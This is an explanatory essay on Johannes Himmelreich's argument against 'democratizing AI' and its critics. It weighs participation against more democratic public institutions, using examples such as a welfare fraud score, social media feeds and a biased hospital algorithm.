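# Himmelreich's "Against 'Democratizing AI'": Wider Participation or More Democratic Institutions

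## What "democratizing AI" can mean, and which meaning Himmelreich opposes

Technology companies, researchers and political philosophers use the phrase "democratizing AI" for several different aims. Some want to make artificial intelligence (AI) cheaper and easier to use. Others want the public to control how companies and governments build and deploy it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes one version of public control, which would involve more people in more decisions about AI. He proposes instead to make the administrative and executive institutions that carry out collective decisions more democratic. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online in January 2022 and in print in August 2023 (volume 38, issue 4, pages 1333–1346), so some replies date it 2022 and others 2023.

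Much of the dispute depends on the difference between participation and democratic legitimation. Participation here means that members of the public, or the people an AI system affects, take part directly in decisions about its design, development or use. Voting for a legislature that later passes a law on AI does not count. Democratic legitimation means making an exercise of power rightful by giving those who live under it a suitable say. One can exist without the other. A regulator that answers to an elected parliament may have democratic legitimation without any participation. A company that invites thousands of users to comment on a product and then ignores them has organized a kind of participation but gained little legitimacy.

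### Four meanings of the phrase

Judging a call to "democratize AI" requires knowing what the caller wants to spread. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, identifies four meanings in the way AI companies talk about it: spreading AI's use, development, profits or governance. If a city welfare office planned to buy an algorithm that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, each meaning would lead to a different demand.

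Democratizing use means making AI easier for many people to obtain and operate. In the welfare case, it might mean a version cheap enough for small towns. Microsoft, for example, promised in 2016 to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all." Stability AI similarly advertised its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a tool that would let billions of people make art.

Democratizing development means helping more people build and change AI systems, for instance by publishing the fraud model's code so that outside programmers can adapt it. Seger and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages and that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year. Democratizing profits means sharing the money AI firms make more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits once those profits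 pass a threshold such as one per cent of the world's economic output.

Democratizing governance means giving a wider group of people influence over whether, how and by whom AI may be used, developed and shared. For the welfare office, this might mean giving claimants a vote on whether it may score them at all. Companies also use the term in this sense. Meta has run large public deliberations on questions about its products, and OpenAI has funded what it called a democratic process for setting rules for AI systems.

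These aims can conflict. A public with real control over AI might decide to restrict access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software, which directly benefits a fairly small group of researchers and which others could use to find new toxins. They conclude that access has democratic value only when the people it affects would choose it, and that a governance process is the way to find out whether they would. They suggest that speakers who only mean "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, would rather keep the wider vocabulary, provided that speakers make clear which meaning they intend. Lin worries about "democracy washing", where the attractive label discourages people from looking closely at what a company is doing.

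Three questions from a study of medical AI can help classify a proposal that is too vague to sort at sight. In *“Democratizing” artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare* (2022), Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler read 35 articles and asked what each proposed to democratize, who made up the "demos" (the people who were to benefit or take part), and what theory of democracy it relied on. One article described a virtual-reality platform on which users could train a model without writing code. That proposal would democratize a set of tools, and its demos consists of biomedical professionals. It belongs under access, even if it is called democratization, because patients gain no say over whether a hospital adopts the resulting model.

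In technical research, the word also usually means access. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched the main archive of language-technology papers and three leading machine-learning conferences for every sentence containing "democra", up to November 2023. After they removed incidental uses, such as the names of parties and organizations and examples quoted from datasets, 916 excerpts from 506 papers remained. Two of the researchers coded these by theme, with near-perfect agreement. The largest group, 213 papers, mentioned democratizing something, while 67 discussed things that democracy needs or benefits from and 58 discussed dangers to it.

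Papers on "democratization" associated the word with access, ease of use and lower costs, whereas papers that mentioned democracy in other ways tended to associate it with deliberation, debate and collective decisions. Of the 213 papers, 59% did not explain how democratization would come about and 75% named no goal for it. Both figures come from one researcher's coding of short excerpts, but the team also read 30 of the papers in full and found none that considered what it was democratizing or planned how to do so. The results are good evidence of what researchers mean by the term, but the search could not find work on public input that avoids the word "democracy", so they don't reliably show how much research on public control exists.

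The access sense has persisted since that sample. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), "democratization" in the current debate still amounts to broad access for businesses, and democratic control of large language models is an illusion because of the technical and organizational effort the models require. That position is more pessimistic than Himmelreich's, whose case against participation does not depend on public control being impossible.

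### The demand Himmelreich opposes

Himmelreich opposes the claim, within the governance sense, that "more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI," at every stage from the first design work to the system's use. Each "more" in this claim is a separate change. A city could consult ten times as many residents about its fraud algorithm without giving any of them more power, or it could give a veto to a committee of twelve. It could also let the public help decide questions that engineers and managers normally settle among themselves, such as which past cases the model should learn from.

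People can be "more involved" to different degrees. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) use a ladder that Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969 to rank kinds of citizen involvement. On the lowest rungs, officials merely educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. Higher up, officials consult them but give their answers little weight. At the top, citizens share the power to decide or hold it outright. Himmelreich does not use the ladder to state the claim, but it can help check any proposal that promises "involvement" without saying what kind.

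The call to democratize AI is also a call for new forms of governance. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, adopt Himmelreich's definition of the call, which is that AI should come under "novel or different forms of democratic governance". They understand this to mean forms beyond the existing democratic state and beyond what AI companies commonly do already. A parliament that passes an ordinary statute on AI therefore governs AI democratically but does not democratize it in this sense.

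Himmelreich says that several authors call for democratizing AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés connect his argument with two works. The older is a 1995 book by Richard Sclove, who held that technologies function as social structures because they open some courses of action, close others, and affect even people who never use them. Sclove concluded that people should have a say in technology much as they do in law. Himmelreich discusses the premise that technologies "profoundly affect and partly constitute" people's circumstances, but rejects it in a footnote as a reason for democratizing technologies.

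The other work is a 2020 essay in *Boston Review* by Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim, which Maas and Moreno Inglés cite as a call for everyone to be involved. The essay is about algorithmic injustice, such as software that performs worse for some racial groups or steers resources away from them. Lin reports that Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim want oversight from "all members of society" as well as from developers, and want the communities most harmed by biased systems to have more direct power over those systems, beginning at the design stage. Their model is San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance of 2019, which banned police use of facial recognition and called for meaningful public input before any decision to fund, acquire or use surveillance technology. The ordinance is an awkward example for a debate about new forms of democracy, because the city's elected legislature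 passed it in the ordinary way and only the provision for public input is participatory.

Lin also counts Pak-Hang Wong among those who call for democratization, as do Wielinga and Buijsman. In a 2020 article, Wong argued that deciding what makes an algorithm fair is partly political, and that democratic procedures should therefore settle it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe his approach as inspired by deliberative democracy, in which citizens exchange reasons before they decide. Wong's view is less close to the position Himmelreich opposes than that of Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim, because one can think the meaning of fairness needs a democratic decision without thinking the whole of society should take part at every stage of a system's life.

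A similar difficulty arises with citizens' juries, in which a few dozen randomly selected residents hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. On the definition that Wielinga and Buijsman borrow, a jury on the welfare office's algorithm would count as a novel form of governance. Lin, however, distinguishes this kind of representative deliberation from direct participation, and reads Himmelreich as objecting only to direct and broad participation. Lin's reading seems to fit better with a claim about *more people*. On that reading, Himmelreich's objections don't automatically apply to citizens' juries. For example, the burden of involving everyone is a much weaker objection to a panel of thirty.

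### The objections and the slogan

Himmelreich raises five objections to the demand:

1. It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not itself create the conditions under which power needs democratic legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because new participatory bodies would overlap with governance structures that already exist.
3. It is costly, and the resources that participation consumes lead to injustices of their own.
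4. It is morally narrow ("myopic" is his word), because popular decision-making about AI would overlook some moral problems and create others.
5. It is the wrong remedy, in theory and in practice, for the injustices that move people to make the demand.

According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, the conditions in the weak-grounds objection are coercive power, pervasive impact and involvement in a cooperative system. The objections are largely independent of one another, and critics have accepted some while rejecting others. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation takes a lot of resources but deny that the grounds for it are weak. Wielinga and Buijsman reject the redundancy objection but take seriously the point that the most marginalized people lack the time and money to take part. A proposal can also survive one objection and fail on another. A welfare office has coercive power over claimants,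 so a claimants' assembly might have good grounds and still duplicate an appeals body that the city already runs.

Himmelreich concludes that what matters is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how." The "how" concerns the agencies, regulators and officials who apply and enforce collective decisions. A legislature may authorize checks for benefit fraud in general terms, but someone in the welfare office chooses the software, sets the score that triggers an investigation and answers claimants' complaints. Himmelreich wants these parts of government to become more democratic in quality, and he does not think adding participants is the way to achieve that.

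Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control over AI, though his title may suggest that he does. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who disagree with him on much else, say that he does not oppose "democratic AI" and that he endorses a deliberative approach to governing it. They also quote his remark that the call to democratize AI "should not emphasize only participation", which leaves room for some participation. Similarly, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes indirect democratic oversight out of concern that participation would be costly, cumbersome and a heavy civic burden, but keeps the goal of making AI democratically legitimate.

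Himmelreich's five objections also don't apply to democratizing AI in the sense of widening access to it. Lin notes that Himmelreich's analysis concerns only the governance of AI. The objections don't support someone who opposes the free release of a powerful model or doubts that Microsoft's products do the public much good, and a company that sells cheap AI tools doesn't need to answer them. They don't apply to schemes to share AI profits either. Himmelreich's opponents would also distinguish access from control. In a talk at the re:publica conference, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) started from the observation that widespread access to generative AI does not by itself give ordinary people control over how companies build and use it.

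Zimmermann has kept defending democratization since the 2020 essay. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken, while granting that democratization may have real drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. In an essay for Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, Zimmermann says the fundamental question is how to "increase direct democratic control over AI in practice". This too is a question about how to democratize AI, and Himmelreich would dispute the word "direct".

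## Deciding whether a use of AI needs democratic approval of its own

Asking the public to help decide about an AI system takes time and money, so whoever proposes it needs to justify it. The usual justification is that the power at stake needs democratic legitimation. Himmelreich's weak-grounds objection is that AI does not itself create that need.

The need for democratic approval arises from coercive power, pervasive impact or involvement in a cooperative system, and on Wielinga and Buijsman's reading any one of these is enough. Coercion is the least clear of the three. Maas and Moreno Inglés complain that Himmelreich leaves the term unspecified, and they take it to involve curtailing people's natural liberties and restricting their autonomy, as a state does when it makes citizens pay taxes. A decision has pervasive impact when it affects much of people's lives, even without force, as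 decisions about an electricity grid do. People are involved in a cooperative system when they contribute to a shared scheme and depend on what others contribute, as with taxes or social insurance. A modern state meets all three conditions, so its citizens can fairly ask why they should accept its decisions.

According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich argues that AI by itself meets none of the conditions for needing democratic approval. It coerces only in sectors that are already coercive, such as public administration and the courts. The pervasive impact comes from the underlying structures of society, and AI neither creates nor extends anyone's involvement in a cooperative system. On this argument, a tax office still can't use AI however it likes, because the office, rather than its software, needs legitimation.

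One way to apply Himmelreich's argument is to identify the institution that uses the system, check which of the conditions its power meets, and then imagine the institution doing the same work without AI. If its coercion, impact or cooperative role would remain much the same, his conclusion follows, and the software needs no democratic approval of its own. His conclusion is less secure if a large part of these would disappear or change.

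### A welfare office's fraud score

Suppose a welfare office scores every claimant each month and investigates those above a cutoff. The office can demand bank statements, stop payments and recover money, so it has coercive power. Its decisions pervasively affect households that live on benefits, which come from a scheme that taxpayers contribute to. Without the score, the office would have the same powers, but caseworkers would choose whom to investigate based on tips or hunches, or at random. On Himmelreich's argument, the office therefore needs democratic legitimation, but using the score creates no additional need for it.

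Wielinga and Buijsman disagree, arguing that fraud-detection systems the Dutch government has used are coercive and so need democratizing by Himmelreich's own criteria. As it stands, this does not answer his argument, because he already accepts that welfare offices coerce people and disputes only whether the software creates any new coercion.

A better argument against Himmelreich starts from who is coerced. The Dutch cases that Wielinga and Buijsman cite include press reports of a Rotterdam algorithm that discriminated against young single mothers and a tax-authority algorithm that selected people on low incomes for extra fraud checks. An office can change whom it investigates without carrying out more investigations. Whether that counts as "new coercion" depends partly on how the term is defined, but those who approved the office's powers may never have approved this way of using them.

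A defender of Himmelreich could reply that any policy change redirects an office's coercive power, and that nobody expects a public vote on each one. That seems right, so the size of the change matters. A score that only sorts files for a caseworker who will read all of them changes little. If a high score automatically suspends payments, it is much harder to argue that the approval the office received years ago covers the new practice.

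Even then, the approval need not take the form of participation. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes a position between Himmelreich and his critics. It holds that people who make decisions through automated systems exercise power that needs legitimation, whether they work for a state or a company, because they affect others' careers, welfare payments, health care and sometimes liberty. But the right method of legitimation depends on the type of power and on how burdensome each method is, a point for which the paper cites Himmelreich. The use of a fraud score might therefore need legitimation, but a method less burdensome than an assembly could provide it.

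Some researchers who favour participation also doubt that it is the right method here. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that the coercive enforcement of law requires stronger validation than participatory exercises can provide, and that exercises convened by private actors or parallel institutions cannot substitute for democratic politics. If the company that sells the fraud score runs a workshop with claimants, it may learn something useful about the product, but the workshop cannot give the office authority to use the score.

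### A social media feed

A social media feed is a harder case for Himmelreich because no public authority backs it. The platform company does not force anyone to open the app, so it does not coerce its users in the ordinary sense of the word. It is also doubtful that a feed draws people into a cooperative system. His critics disagree with him about pervasive impact and do not rest their case on the cooperation condition.

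Wielinga and Buijsman say that many people can hardly avoid using feeds and search engines. These systems affect what information people see and how they relate to each other, and their designers make some of them addictive. Himmelreich answers that AI always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant impact. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines exist, and affect so many people, only because of their algorithms.

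The reply is convincing for search engines, which couldn't exist without an algorithm to find and rank pages. It is weaker for feeds. A social network could list friends' posts in order of time, and people would still use it to keep in touch and argue about politics, partly because everyone they know is there. Ranking probably accounts for much of what users see and how long they stay, but it is too strong to say that social networks have an impact "only because of their algorithms".

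Himmelreich could still attribute the impact to the company and not to its software, but this helps him less than it did with the welfare office. The office that uses the fraud score operates under a statute and an elected government, while a platform is controlled by executives and shareholders. If a feed's influence is pervasive enough to need democratic legitimation, the company lacks that legitimation unless existing law already supplies it. The weak-grounds objection would then count against the slogan "democratize AI" but leave a good case for democratic control of large platforms, which would probably satisfy most people who use the slogan about feeds.

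### Whether it matters that people cannot opt out

Maas and Moreno Inglés reject Himmelreich's claim that AI does not coerce. They concede that, unlike a tax law, AI does not make people perform a particular act. But they argue that it coerces in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts rely on it so heavily that people in modern digital societies have no choice but to live under it. They base this on Sclove's view of technologies as social structures and on Iason Gabriel's argument that AI is part of the background structure of society.

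They also grant that Himmelreich may be right that a single application, considered alone, creates no new coercion. That is a large concession, because someone judging a proposal is usually judging a single application. Their broader claim supports giving the public a say in how far society should depend on AI, but it does not show that a particular fraud score needs approval of its own.

This broader "coercion" also seems unlikely to create the same need for legitimation. People cannot opt out of electricity or bookkeeping either, but it would be odd to say that bookkeeping coerces them. Coercion needs justifying because someone imposes a decision on someone else. A society can come to depend on AI through thousands of separate purchases without anyone imposing that result. Such dependence may well meet the condition of pervasive impact, so the reply would be stronger if it relied on that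 condition instead of coercion.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether ethics experts or the people an AI system affects should choose the norms it follows. On their more precise account, AI itself does not coerce, but the person or organization that sets its norms may coerce others through it. They compare this to the situation of someone whose abusive partner limits what they can do with their own bank account.

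Whether an AI's makers coerce its customers depends on the alternatives. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. A customer who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to a shop, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and is very hard to avoid, its makers may be coercing the customer.

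A benefit claimant has no rival welfare office to turn to. Users of a feed do have alternatives, but leaving is harder for some than for others. A shopkeeper who gets nearly all her customers through one platform is closer to being coerced than a teenager who divides his time among four. Anyone whose argument depends on people being unable to leave therefore has to show that this is true of particular people and a particular system.

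### Whether the software can be separated from its setting

Maas and Moreno Inglés also deny that the pervasive impact comes only from social structures. They argue that nobody can separate the software from the people who build and deploy it, and that its developers necessarily build values into it. For instance, how developers define a "fair" system affects how it treats specific groups. Lin gives the example of an algorithm widely used in US hospitals that systematically gave fewer resources to Black patients. The hospitals existed before the algorithm, but it helped determine how they treated different patients.

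Taken alone, this argument also weakens the critics' case. If nobody can separate the software's impact from the institution's, nobody can show that the software has an impact of its own that calls for separate approval.

A more careful sociotechnical view, which treats software, staff, rules and users as one system, avoids this difficulty. Its proponents accept Himmelreich's point that the system as a whole creates the need for legitimation, but disagree with how he divides decisions within it. As critics read him, he wants democratic institutions to control coarse-grained decisions, such as standards of performance, and would leave fine-grained ones, such as which data to train a model on, to experts and developers. They object that fine-grained decisions often determine what the coarse-grained ones mean in practice. Suppose neighbours who share solar power agree to charge their electric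 cars "fairly". One scheduling program uses the power very efficiently but gives drivers little choice about when to charge. Another is less efficient but lets drivers choose their hours and varies the price. The engineer who chooses between them in effect decides what "fairly" means.

The same problem arises at the welfare office. When a city council votes to "focus checks on high-risk claimants", whoever sets the risk cutoff still decides how many innocent households the city will investigate for each fraud it finds. The sociotechnical reply is right that approval in general terms can leave politically important choices open, but this does not mean that every technical choice is political, or that a new public body should make the ones that are. The office could ask the council to set the cutoff.

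### A say as protection against domination

Wielinga and Buijsman have a further argument for democratizing AI that does not depend on Himmelreich's three conditions. They want a reason for participation that would hold even if the results stayed the same. They contrast this with arguments from outcomes, such as Holm's (2023) view that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that helps doctors decide on referrals. On such a view, patients should have a say only if their involvement improves the results.

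Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young argued that a just society lets people take part in determining their own actions and the conditions under which they act. The opposite is domination, in which other people can set those conditions "without reciprocation", so those affected have no power in return. Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to some AI systems, whose builders and operators shape what others can do. If those others have no influence over the builders and operators, they are dominated, even if the system happens to treat them well. An effective say would give them some power in return.

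Maas and Moreno Inglés reach a similar conclusion using Philip Pettit's account of domination as subjection to someone else's arbitrary will. Subjects of a benevolent dictator have no guarantee that he will keep treating them well. The same goes for people whom developers invite to take part in design, if the developers can exclude them at any moment or ignore what they say. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore argue that voluntary consultation does not end domination, however many people take part.

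The argument from domination avoids the weak-grounds objection because it requires only that some people hold power over others through AI without answering to them for it, even if AI creates no new power. But it is hard to say how much influence counts as domination. Wielinga and Buijsman call this a somewhat open question and assume that less than total control is enough. Without some threshold, a landlord, a supermarket chain and whoever writes the school timetable would all count as dominating people, and the argument would no longer show which uses of AI need special attention.

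They also accept that a system ordered by a democratically elected government does not dominate the citizens it affects, because those citizens had an indirect part in the decision. The system may still oppress some of them, for instance by reinforcing harmful stereotypes or because nobody gave their perspective due weight. This matters for the fraud score because civil servants often develop such systems without a policy decision by the government, according to a 2021 study of Dutch municipalities that Wielinga and Buijsman cite. Two towns could therefore use the same score, with the same error rate, and only the town whose council never voted on it would dominate its claimants.

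That result follows from caring about how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. It also brings Wielinga and Buijsman closer to Himmelreich than their disagreement suggests. If the problem is that officials acted without answering to anyone, better democratic control of them would solve it, which is roughly what he recommends. The argument is stronger against him in the case of the feed, where no elected government ordered the ranking.

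Wielinga and Buijsman support their emphasis on procedure with psychological research going back to the 1970s, which found that people are more satisfied with a result, favourable or not, when they think the process was fair. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and co-authors in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's basic rules did not make participants see it as fairer. They could then try out different allocations, discuss them with their group and depart from the algorithm's recommendation. This control significantly raised perceived fairness, even though 80% of the groups kept the recommended allocation.

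Wielinga and Buijsman's explanation is that people valued being heard and seeing that their needs had been considered. But they acknowledge that participants may instead have discovered, by trying the alternatives, that the algorithm's allocation was already the best one, and judged it fair for that reason. In that case, participants did care about the outcome. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because the same feature gave people both a voice and information about the result.

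The experiment also cannot show that a procedure is legitimate, since people can feel that they have been treated fairly when they have not. A welfare office could take advantage of this by offering claimants a form of control it expects almost nobody to use. The participants held the control themselves, in small groups that could discuss the division, so their position was very different from that of a claimant represented by a few people in a citywide system. The experiment gives some reason to think that people value control they don't end up using, but it is weak evidence for any particular way of democratizing AI.

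### From a need for justification to a need for democracy

Even if a system coerces people, more argument is needed to show that they should decide how it works. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims that a defender of democratic alignment has to establish: that people can coerce users through an AI system's norms, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it by other means.

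Experts could try to prevent the coercion by keeping several AI systems with different norms available at all times. This might work for feeds, but it would hardly work for a welfare office, which cannot let claimants choose the fraud score that suits them best.

Experts could also try to justify their choice of norms despite moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum mention the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which gives each moral view a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose experts give a weight of 0.6 to a view that rates a lower fraud cutoff at +5, and 0.4 to a view that rates it at −10, while both rate the present cutoff at 0. The lower cutoff scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so the rule picks the present cutoff. This justification is no stronger than the case for the rule, and democrats could object that it is the wrong kind of justification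 for coercing people.

Democratic procedures have a similar weakness. Any voting procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of those affected might reasonably reject, so it must itself be justified before it can justify a decision. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to regulate the AI system. If officials then add the missing rules, the worry about illegitimate coercion returns.

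Steingrüber and Baum conclude that, at least for some uses, the best approach may combine expert judgement with public input on selected questions, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. For the fraud score, statisticians could estimate how many frauds each cutoff would miss and how many innocent households it would put under investigation. Claimants and taxpayers have a much stronger case for being heard on which of those errors the city should be more willing to accept, since that is not a statistical question.

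## Weighing what participation costs and whether it repairs injustice

Claimants who ought to have a say in how a welfare office uses a fraud score still need time to take part. Himmelreich's objection to the burden of participation is partly about who has that time. In a passage that Wielinga and Buijsman quote, he says that the most marginalized people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" or simply the freedom to organize, and that this "taints the democratic process". The burden would be a problem even if everyone could bear it equally. Since they can't, a process intended to help the worst-off may give most of the influence to residents who are already comfortable.

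### Time and money

Invented figures can illustrate how much time participation might take. Suppose a city has 200,000 adults and makes 36 decisions a year about AI. If every adult spent four hours on each decision, the total would be 28.8 million hours (200,000 × 4 × 36), about as much as 17,000 people working full time. Each adult would give up 144 hours a year, more than three working weeks. If the city instead chose 30 residents for each decision, and each spent 20 hours on it, the total would be 21,600 hours (30 × 20 × 36), or about 13 full-time jobs. Paying them €20 an hour would cost €432,000 a year.

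On these figures, the objection is decisive against asking everyone about everything, which is close to the demand Himmelreich describes. For panels, it only raises a budgeting question. The city could cut the bill to €48,000 by holding panels only for the four most important decisions, though it would also need moderators, expert witnesses and staff.

Defenders of participation can fairly answer that democracy has always been slow and expensive, and that most people still think it worthwhile. But that doesn't show that a particular panel is worth having. The welfare office could spend the same €432,000 on caseworkers who check high scores before anyone loses a payment. Whoever proposes the panel should be able to say which errors it would catch that the caseworkers would miss.

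Wielinga and Buijsman address the unfairness of participation more than its expense. They propose paying participants, so more people can afford to attend, and making special arrangements to represent oppressed groups. The second proposal matters because a lottery can miss a small group. If 5% of the city's adults claim a particular benefit, a random panel of 30 will include 1.5 claimants on average, and about one panel in five will include none. An office that wants claimants' views on its fraud score therefore has to reserve places for them or recruit them separately.

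It is harder to decide how to choose these representatives, and Wielinga and Buijsman leave the question open. People may more readily accept elected representatives, while a lottery may produce representatives who more closely resemble the public. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that any system of representation has this difficulty, so it is not a specific objection to participation in decisions about AI.

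Some people will be unable to participate however much the city pays. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that many people who deal with an unemployment-benefit agency are unable to work, and so unable to do the work of participating. They suggest that officials could use informal conversations to get to know claimants and learn about their needs. But they doubt that this can fully replace participation, because representation is unlikely to be effective if nobody from the group takes part.

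### Using people's knowledge without giving them power

Participation can also be unfair to the people who do attend. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's concern about "epistemic exploitation", in which one group's knowledge systematically benefits another group that gives nothing back. One example is a university that expects its Black staff to do extra work explaining how to handle diversity. Something similar could happen if claimants told the company that sells the fraud score why people miss appointments or fill in forms wrongly. The company could use this information to improve its product and sell it to other cities, while the claimants received nothing.

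Pohlhaus also objects to asking excluded people to repair the results of their own exclusion. She compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. In some forums, the people who ask for testimony are also unable to take it in. When people of colour describe small everyday slights, for example, a committee may want proof that each incident was not a misunderstanding. Hardly anyone could supply that proof, so there is little point in their testifying.

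Wielinga and Buijsman think organizers can reduce these problems. Organizers can pay participants, let them decide which issues to discuss, and keep a record of what they say so that anyone can check whether it had an effect. They can also focus on governance, such as whether to use the fraud score at all, instead of on the score's design. These decisions require less specialized work from claimants and give them more control. People may still not feel free to decline an invitation from an office that decides whether they can pay the rent.

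These precautions are sensible, but the evidence on what organizers do in practice is less encouraging. Lin cites interviews from 2021 in which AI researchers and practitioners said they felt caught between an ambitious ideal of participation and their limited time and resources. A 2023 study of participation in industry laboratories found that it was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. Himmelreich's objection is therefore a strong prediction about poorly funded participation, which seems to be the usual kind. Someone who proposes a better kind can answer the objection, but only if the proposal includes enough funding to carry it out.

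### What a public may fail to notice

Himmelreich objects that popular decisions about AI would be morally myopic. Even a well-informed, well-meaning group can miss an injustice that does not show up in the facts it thinks to ask about, so his objection is not a complaint that ordinary people are ignorant or selfish.

The hospital algorithm that gave fewer resources to Black patients shows how this can happen. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim explain that US hospitals used it to choose patients with complex needs for special outpatient programmes. The algorithm used medical costs to measure need, and patients with the same risk score had the same average costs whether they were Black or white. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Without the bias, the percentage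 of Black patients receiving the extra help would have risen from 17.7 to more than 46.

If a citizens' panel had asked whether the algorithm predicted costs as well for Black patients as for white ones, the answer would have been yes, and the panel might have approved it. The panel might also have made a mistake by looking at one system at a time. Himmelreich and Lim say that structural injustice accumulates, so the harm from one algorithm can seem small until one adds the effects of housing, schooling and everything else. A public body that reviews a fraud score and later a hiring tool could find each acceptable without considering their combined effect on the same families.

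This argument is a poor case against participation because experts missed the problem too when they chose cost as the measure of need. Himmelreich and Lim themselves say that even social scientists struggle to capture structural injustice, and that computer scientists and public administrators can hardly be expected to do so on their own. An agency left to make the decision would still be prone to miss such problems.

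A wider group might also notice more. Lin draws on the view that groups with varied experience and ways of thinking make better decisions on complicated questions than more uniform groups do. A patient who had struggled to get a referral might well have asked why the hospital equated low spending with good health. But researchers established the bias in 2019 by comparing the scores with patients' underlying health, and a panel would have needed the same data. A public body that can order an independent audit is much better placed to find such bias than one that can only discuss a supplier's presentation.

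Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, gives a more general answer to the charge that democracies decide badly. She grants that misinformation can distort democratic decisions and that polarized publics may ignore expertise, but says that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave control of a social media feed to its owners, but it is less effective against Himmelreich because his alternative is a more democratic public administration.

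Her practical proposals are more useful here. She wants journalists and activists to uncover agreements between technology companies and public bodies and explain what is at stake before officials sign them. For example, several German states use police software made by the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData and VeRA, which conceal where it comes from. If a reporter makes such a purchase public, residents can object to it without spending 20 hours on a panel. This would partly answer the cost objection and reduce some of the ignorance, but it would still favour people with the time to read the report and the connections to act on it.

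### Why a fair vote can leave an injustice in place

Himmelreich's wrong-remedy objection is that democratic procedures won't necessarily cure injustices such as discriminatory hiring software. According to Lin, he argues mainly from two conceptions of democracy: a "minimalist" one, in which democracy is mostly a matter of competitive elections, and an "aggregative" one, in which it is mostly a fair way of adding up what people want. Under both, people are formally equal, but their preferences need not be just.

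Suppose a town of 10,000 adults votes on whether to lower the cutoff for its fraud score. A lower cutoff would save each of 9,500 taxpayers €10 a year, or €95,000 in total, and cost each of 500 claimants €300 in delayed or lost payments, or €150,000 in total. If everyone votes for their own interest, the lower cutoff wins by 9,500 votes to 500, and a fair vote makes the worst-off group worse off. According to Lin, Himmelreich thinks majority rule can exclude marginalized people in this way and so reinforce the inequalities that prompted the call for democracy.

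Himmelreich's work with the philosopher Désirée Lim explains more fully what a remedy would have to change. They follow Iris Marion Young, whose account of domination Wielinga and Buijsman also use. For Young, the structure of a society includes its institutional rules, everyday routines, and physical things such as roads and buildings. Together, these can produce structural injustice without anyone intending it.

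Young's example is Sandy, a single mother whose building a property developer has bought. She can't afford a flat near her job, so she chooses one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car to get to work. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance. She doesn't have the money, so she and her children may become homeless. The landlords, the bank and the developer may all have treated her politely and obeyed the law. A public could not put things right by voting down any single decision.

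The same goes for the hospitals. Himmelreich and Lim list several possible reasons why the health system spends less on Black patients, including stereotypes among medical staff, longer distances to clinics and patients' lack of trust in medicine. Engineers could make the algorithm predict health instead of cost, and that would be worth doing, but it would not bring clinics closer or give patients a reason to trust doctors. Himmelreich and Lim want reform to target the causes that keep an injustice going today, whatever first caused it.

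A panel with power over an algorithm has no power over where hospitals build clinics, which supports Himmelreich's objection. But neither does an expert regulator that deals only with AI. The argument therefore shows that governing AI is a limited way of dealing with racial inequality in health, whoever does the governing, but not that participation is a worse way of governing AI than the alternatives.

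Himmelreich and Lim also give participation a larger role than the wrong-remedy objection might suggest. They say justice involves public deliberation and contestation, because people who live under power must be able to make sense of it. They also think technology companies that employ too few women run a considerable risk of producing AI that perpetuates gender injustice. If leaving people out of a company's engineering team is risky, leaving them out of a public decision presumably is too.

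### When participation might reduce injustice

Wielinga and Buijsman reject the wrong-remedy objection because they think a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help with algorithmic injustice. By "effectively" they mean that decision-makers give a group's views due weight, so one claimant with one vote among thirty would not be enough. They agree with Himmelreich that majority voting alone would probably be inadequate. Their claim that effective representation helps is plausible, but they offer no case in which it made an AI system less unjust. They also say only that it would "contribute" to a solution, which is compatible with Himmelreich's point that it need not provide one.

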